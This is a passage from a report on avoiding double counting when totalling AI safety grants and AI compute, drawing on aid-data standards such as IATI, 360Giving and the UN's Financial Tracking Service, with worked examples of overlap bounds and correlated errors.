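2. List every legal entity inside the perimeter, with its former names, its parent company and any projects it hosts.
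3. Record both parties to each transfer, with the amount and the date.
4. Choose one counting point. For money this is the source, the intermediary or the final spender, and for chips it is the owner or the user.
5. Remove each transfer once, from one party's figure.
6. Compare the result with a total that rests on different evidence.
7. Publish the deductions next to the total.

The procedure needs records with these fields:

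| Field | For a grant | For compute | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | Grant number | Lease number | Counting two copies of one record |
| Both parties | Payer and recipient | Owner and user | Missing a transfer because a name differs |
| Parent record | The grant that supplied the money | The lease that supplied the chips | Losing the trail at an intermediary |
| Amount and unit | Sum and currency | Number and model of chips | Adding unlike quantities |
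| Dates | Payment date and years covered | Start and end of the rental | Counting one item in two periods |
| Status | Pledged, committed or paid | Ordered, installed or running | Adding a promise to its fulfilment |
| Part passed on | Amount for regranting | Amount rented out | Removing too much or too little |
| Location | Country of the work | Site address | Listing one site under two names |

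The check in step 6 is useful only if the two totals come from different data. For example, an analyst can check an estimate of a developer's compute based on its power against one based on its spending. But if an analyst made a list of chip owners by dividing up sales figures, the list can't be used to check those figures.

A published deduction could be as short as "AISTOF to Manifund, 2025, $1.75 million, removed from Manifund's figure, source: Manifund's account records". A reader who disagrees with it can add the amount back without redoing the rest of the calculation. Where the size of an overlap is unknown, the analyst should say so. The CALP Network, which studies cash and voucher aid, removed the transfers it could identify from its data and warned that its figures might still be too high in some cases.

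### Former names and hosted projects

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Suppose an analyst downloaded its list of grants that October, when the year's total was 300, and again in 2026, when the total for the full year was 409. Software that treats the two names as separate funders would add the two totals and report 709 instead of 409.

Comparing grants one by one may miss duplicates because funders also revise amounts. Open Philanthropy, for example, revised its grant to Longview from $15.2 million to $16.0 million. If a database lists the first amount under the funder's old name and the second under its new name, neither the funder nor the amount matches, and the grant is counted as $31.2 million. A permanent grant number would prevent this double counting.

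Renaming can also hide a transfer. Macroscopic used to be called Polaris Ventures, and before that the Center for Emerging Risk Research. If a donor's old list shows 5 paid to Polaris Ventures, and the perimeter includes only "Macroscopic", the payment looks like spending on an outsider. The total then counts both the 5 and any grants Macroscopic made from it.

The list of entities needs dates as well as names, because a merger such as SpaceX's with xAI turns two entries into one. Hosted projects also need their own entries. The Long-Term Future Fund began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so an early gift to the fund may appear under the Centre's name.

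Aid organisations use identifiers to deal with such problems. The World Health Organization's identifier is XM-DAC-928, however a publisher spells its name. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office assigns the codes for British government bodies and updates its list, *IATI organisation identifiers for UK government organisations* (2023), as departments change. Outside government, there is often no such authority. IATI's *Aid in Motion* points out that no central list covers the thousands of organisations that don't publish aid data themselves.

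Without identifiers, somebody has to compare names to find duplicates. *SQL Methodology* (2022), by the open aid data campaign group Publish What You Fund, includes steps for finding the organisations with the most double counts, listing the variants of their names and marking the duplicate projects for removal.

### Linking a payment to its receipt

The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) maintains a common format for publishing aid projects and payments. Every organisation and every activity, such as a project or programme, has an identifier. In an example from IATI, organisation A gives organisation B £500 under activity A1. B publishes the receipt, naming A as the provider and A1 as the provider's activity. A names B as the receiver and, if it can, B's activity. An analyst who finds £500 in both sets of records can then tell that it is one payment.

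The health charity Amref Flying Doctors used the same fields to report €321,108 from Plan Nederland on 7 April 2020, giving identifiers for both organisations and both activities.

IATI's format also separates disbursements, which go to another organisation, from expenditure, which has no outside recipient to name. These match the "pays to the next in line" and "spends itself" columns in the earlier example of a foundation, a regranter, an institute and a contractor. If every member reports both, the consolidated total is the sum of their expenditure and their disbursements to outsiders.

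The same links would work for chips, without anyone having to publish serial numbers. Suppose a cloud company supplies 20,000 H100e to a second company under lease 17, and the second company rents 5,000 of them to a developer under lease 42. The three companies report 20,000, 20,000 and 5,000, for a total of 45,000. If the record for lease 42 lists lease 17 as its parent, an analyst can see that there are only 20,000, with 5,000 at the developer and 15,000 still at the second company.

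### How often the fields are filled in

Most aid publishers leave out the information that this matching needs. McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Geometry of Global Aid*, tried to trace payments between organisations through 10.9 million IATI records. They began with 3.74 million disbursements and cleaned them as follows:

| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicates removed | About 81,000 |
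| Records that one publisher had copied from others, removed | 17,715 |
| Recipients identified from their names | 269,090 |
| Payments with a known payer and recipient | 1,330,963 |
| Payments from an organisation to itself, removed | 279,898 |
| Payments left | 1,051,065 |

Only 37% of the disbursements left after the first two steps had a known payer and recipient. These accounted for about half of the value, because some large funders report well. The median funder identified the recipients of 7.7% of its disbursements, and 46% of funders identified no recipients.

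McCarthy and colleagues assigned an identifier to a name only if the name appeared with identifiers at least three times, and with the same one at least 90% of the time. This supplied the recipient for about a fifth of the payments with two known parties. A stricter rule would have left more recipients unknown, while a looser one would have linked organisations that never paid each other. Deleting exact duplicates can also remove real payments, since a funder can make two equal payments to the same charity on the same day.

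In these records, payments to organisations that were themselves funders made up 28.9% of the identified value of $1.03 trillion, or about $298 billion. Some of that money will appear again as payments made by the recipients. The share of the unidentified half that went to other funders is unknown. Applying the 28.9% to it would be risky, because publishers that name their recipients may fund different kinds of organisation from those that don't.

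Links between activities used to be even rarer. Publish What You Fund's *Traceability, or not?* (2019) counted fewer than 5,000 links among more than a million activities, and 99% of them were to or from the British, Dutch and Belgian aid ministries. Some donors required the organisations they funded to publish their own data, which may explain why the links clustered around so few funders.

Reporting has improved since then. *Aid Transparency Index 2024* (Tilley and Jenkins, 2024) assessed 50 large aid organisations and found that ten had begun using standard references for their partners since 2022, while 17 had increased the number they used. Smaller organisations remain hard to follow. IATI's *Interactive Analysis* (2025) mapped about 17,000 organisations. Only 165 of them were consistently referenced by ten or more partners, and more than 10,000 appeared just once.

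A public reference list makes errors easier to fix. After IATI put its list online, one publisher noticed 243 places where it had given an organisation's identifier but left out the name. It corrected them within a week (IATI, 2026).

### Marking grants that will be regranted

360Giving, a British charity, runs a data standard for publishing grants. Its *Following the money* explains that the standard originally couldn't distinguish grants meant for regranting from other grants, so £1 million that a local funder regranted could look like £2 million.

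To prevent double counting, 360Giving has a field that marks a grant as money for regranting. Its *Guide to regranting* lists seven codes for the field, including ones for pooled funds, fiscal sponsors and endowments. Only the funder that gives the money to the intermediary fills in the field. An analyst can then leave out the marked grants and count the intermediary's onward grants instead.

The guide's sample data contain four grants worth £90,000 in total. Two of them, worth £75,000, are for regranting, and leaving those out gives £15,000. If the two intermediaries publish £75,000 of onward grants, adding these brings the total back to £90,000. But if the intermediary that received £50,000 publishes nothing, the total is only £40,000. The regranting flag therefore works best when the analyst checks that each intermediary's grants are in the data before removing the payment to it.

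A regranting code doesn't show how much of a grant is regranted. The "multipurpose" code covers grants that pay partly for regranting and partly for other work. If a grant of 100 includes 40 for regranting, removing the whole grant leaves out the 60 for other work, and keeping it can count the 40 twice. Codes may also be missing from older data, since 360Giving's *Launching a new way to identify regranting* says that some funders won't go back and mark their earlier grants.

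In *Adding a re-grant field*, an online discussion about the standard, one participant suggested that regranters should instead name the grant their money came from, so that analysts could follow the money from grant to grant, as in IATI's format. Another objected that small regranters would have to trace the origin of every grant they made, whereas relatively few grants to intermediaries need a flag. 360Giving chose the simpler method, a flag, which is enough to remove overlaps but not to find out whose money reached a project.

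### Money passed on or carried over

The United Nations' Financial Tracking Service (FTS) records humanitarian funding reported by donors and recipients. According to the guide *Financial Tracking Service (FTS)*, FTS staff review and cross-check all the data by hand before posting them. This prevents a contribution from being counted twice when both donor and recipient report it, but it can't capture funding that nobody reported. Development Initiatives' *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2023* says that the exact amounts passing from first recipients to their partners are unknown because reporting is incomplete and inconsistent.

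For grants that cover several years, FTS keeps a "parent" record for the whole grant and a "child" record for each year. Development Initiatives explains that it removes the dollar amount from the parent so that the money appears only in the children. A three-year grant of $30 million might become three records of $10 million each, linked by an identifier to a parent with no dollar amount. The same method would suit multi-year AI safety grants, which some lists now enter in full in the first year.

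Records also need a field for unspent money. The funding that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, reports as available to its operations includes money carried over from earlier years, according to its *Funding Updates* (2025). Suppose an agency receives 100 in one year, spends 70, and receives 80 in the next. It has 100 available in the first year and 110 in the second. Both figures are correct, but adding them counts the 30 carried over twice, giving a total of 210 when donors gave 180.

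A simple reporting rule can prevent double counting without the need to match records. UNHCR's *Financial Tracking 3RP Inter-Agency Appeal* (2019), a guide for organisations helping Syrian refugees and their host countries, told these organisations to report money from governments and other donors but, with one exception, to leave out money from UN agencies, which the agencies' own reports already covered. Such a rule fails if a UN agency reports only what it spends itself, because then neither the agency nor the recipient reports the transfer.

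### Bounds for an overlap of unknown size

Even without any record of transfers, two totals limit each other. Let a and b be the totals and o the overlap between them. The combined total, or union, is a + b − o. The overlap can't be negative and can't exceed the smaller total, so:

max(a, b) ≤ union ≤ a + b

This range can be wide, as FTS data for 2011 show. According to IASC (2014), a committee of humanitarian agencies, donors alone reported $5.8 billion of contributions, recipient agencies alone reported $4.1 billion, and both reported $3.2 billion. Donors' reports therefore totaled $9.0 billion and agencies' reports totaled $7.3 billion. An analyst with only those two totals would know only that contributions were between $9.0 billion and $16.3 billion. Matching the reports gave a total of $13.2 billion.

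With more lists, the union is at least the largest total and at most the sum of all the totals. Ten lists totaling 10 each could have a union anywhere from 10 to 100, so these bounds soon become too wide to be useful without information about who paid whom.

Even a rough estimate of how much of a regranter's money came from a counted funder can narrow the range for total funding considerably. Suppose the funder gave away 50, including grants to the regranter, and the regranter paid out 10. Without double counting, their combined total is between 50 and 60. If the regranter received 40% to 60% of its money from the funder, and its grants drew on all its donors in proportion, then 4 to 6 of the 10 is already in the funder's total. Subtracting this overlap from 60 leaves 54 to 56.

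The regranter's income can show the minimum and maximum amount of its grants that came from the counted funder, without relying on proportions. Suppose it had no reserves, received 5 from the counted funder and 7 from other donors, and made 10 in grants. The other donors' money can't have paid for more than 7 of the 10, so between 3 and 5 came from the counted funder. Reserves from earlier years would lower the minimum, because they might have paid for some of the grants.

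### Errors that move together

Suppose there are ten such regranters. Removing 4 to 6 for each gives a total of 40 to 60, but if the errors are independent, the ten shares are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Some will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

The errors are usually related. An analyst who lacks accounts for most regranters will probably take a share from one fund or survey and apply it to all ten. If that share is too high, all ten deductions are too large. A single event, such as a major donor's withdrawal, can also make every share out of date.

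If each deduction has a standard deviation σ (a measure of its typical error) and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation for n regranters is:

σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

A deduction that is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6 has a standard deviation of about 0.58. For ten regranters this gives:

| Relation between the errors | Standard deviation | 90% range for the amount to remove |
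|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 1.8 | 47–53 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 43–57 |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 5.8 | 41–59 |

An analyst who assumes independence when the errors are identical would publish a range only a third as wide as it should be. Compute estimates have the same problem because they often share a conversion factor. If every chip needs 10% more power than an analyst assumes, every power-based estimate is 10% too high, and adding more companies doesn't cancel the error.

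Shared errors distort comparisons less than totals. If five of the regranters work in Europe and five in the United States, and all ten shares are wrong by the same amount, the deductions for the two regions are still equal. A ranking or growth rate can therefore be more reliable than the totals used to calculate it.

Errors in the split between funders can also cancel out exactly. If two counted funders supply all of a regranter's money, their totals already include the whole 10, however it is split between them. An analyst who wants only the total doesn't need to research the split.

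### Removing a transfer twice

The opposite mistake is to subtract a transfer from both parties. Suppose a funder pays out 100, of which 40 goes to a regranter that passes on all 40:

| Treatment of the transfer | Funder | Regranter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not removed | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Removed from the funder | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Removed from the regranter | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Removed from both | 60 | 0 | 60 |

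The last row omits 40 that people actually spent. This can easily happen when an analyst combines one data set that excludes grants to regranters with another that excludes grants made with other funders' money. *Adding a re-grant field* also notes that if the funder and the regranter both flagged their grants, a user who filtered out every flagged grant would undercount.

Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips and rents 40,000 of them to a developer. If the cloud company reports only the 60,000 it uses itself, and the developer reports only chips that it owns, neither company counts the 40,000 rented chips.

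Checking a total against its bounds sometimes reveals that a transfer has been removed twice. A total of 60 is impossible, for example, because the funder alone paid out 100. But if the regranter also passes on 50 from donors outside the perimeter, its outlay rises to 90 and the correct total is 150 (100 + 90 − 40). Removing the transfer twice then gives 110, which looks plausible because it is above the funder's 100. A better safeguard is a field that records whether each figure is gross or net and which transfers its compiler has already removed.

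### Confidentiality and commercial secrecy

Some payers have good reasons not to publish their partners' names. IATI lets organisations consider confidentiality when deciding how much detail to give. Tilley and Jenkins note that development banks' contracts with private companies tend to include broader confidentiality clauses, which limit what the banks can disclose.

An anonymous donor could have the same code in every recipient's records. If two regranters each report receiving 20 from donor X7, an analyst knows that one donor gave 40. If both write "anonymous", there could be one donor or two, and merging the two entries would be a guess. McCarthy and colleagues similarly kept a separate "unknown" recipient for each funder when recipients were unnamed, because a single one would have looked like an enormous organisation at the centre of the aid system.

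Replacing donors' names with codes gives them little anonymity, because few people give tens of millions of dollars to AI safety and the size and date of a gift may be enough to identify the donor. The regranter could instead publish one sum, for example that 5 of the 10 it paid out came from funders on a stated list. An analyst who counts exactly those funders needs nothing more to remove the overlap. For an analyst who counts only some of them, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 5.

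Cloud companies and AI developers have more to lose from publishing leases, since a large new rental may reveal a developer's plans to its rivals. They could publish after a delay, which would work for annual totals but not for tracking current capacity. They could also publish ranges. If each of four leases is listed as "200,000 to 300,000 H100e", the overlap to remove is between 800,000 and 1.2 million H100e.

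A trusted third party could collect the exact records in confidence, remove the overlaps and publish only totals. Even then, readers can work out confidential figures from the totals. Epoch AI's estimates for five developers add up to 6.13 million H100e. If those were confidential figures, and the third party published both that total and the 4.39 million total for the four developers other than OpenAI, anyone could subtract to get OpenAI's 1.74 million. If a total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. The third party therefore has to limit which subtotals it publishes, which makes the data less useful for answering new questions.

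### The work of reporting

Third parties also depend on organisations to answer their requests for data. In a 2019 survey on multi-year humanitarian funding, Development Initiatives received figures from 11 of 24 governments and 10 of 37 aid organisations. It couldn't reconcile the two sets, partly because the samples differed in size and partly because aid organisations also receive private money. Many contributors to the CALP Network's research had to gather their data by hand, and not all used the same method.

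A shared format reduces this work, because an organisation can prepare its data once for all users. The UK government's guidance *Publishing grant data* tells government grant-makers to use 360Giving's standard. Analysts can also request less data, because removing overlaps requires details only of payments between organisations inside the perimeter, which are a small share of all payments. In the aid data that McCarthy and colleagues traced, only 8% of the links between organisations led to another funder. Reporting those links well would take much less work than tracing every payment to its final recipient, though each funder would need an up-to-date list of the others.

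Outside checks improve the records for as long as the checks continue. In the 2024 Aid Transparency Index, the average score rose by 6 points between the first and final assessments, after Publish What You Fund told the organisations what was wrong with their data. Data quality had tended to slip between editions of the index. The checks also need their own funding. Devex's *How the Aid Transparency Index rose from the dead* reports that the 2026 edition seemed to have been cancelled for lack of money before its publisher found a new business model.
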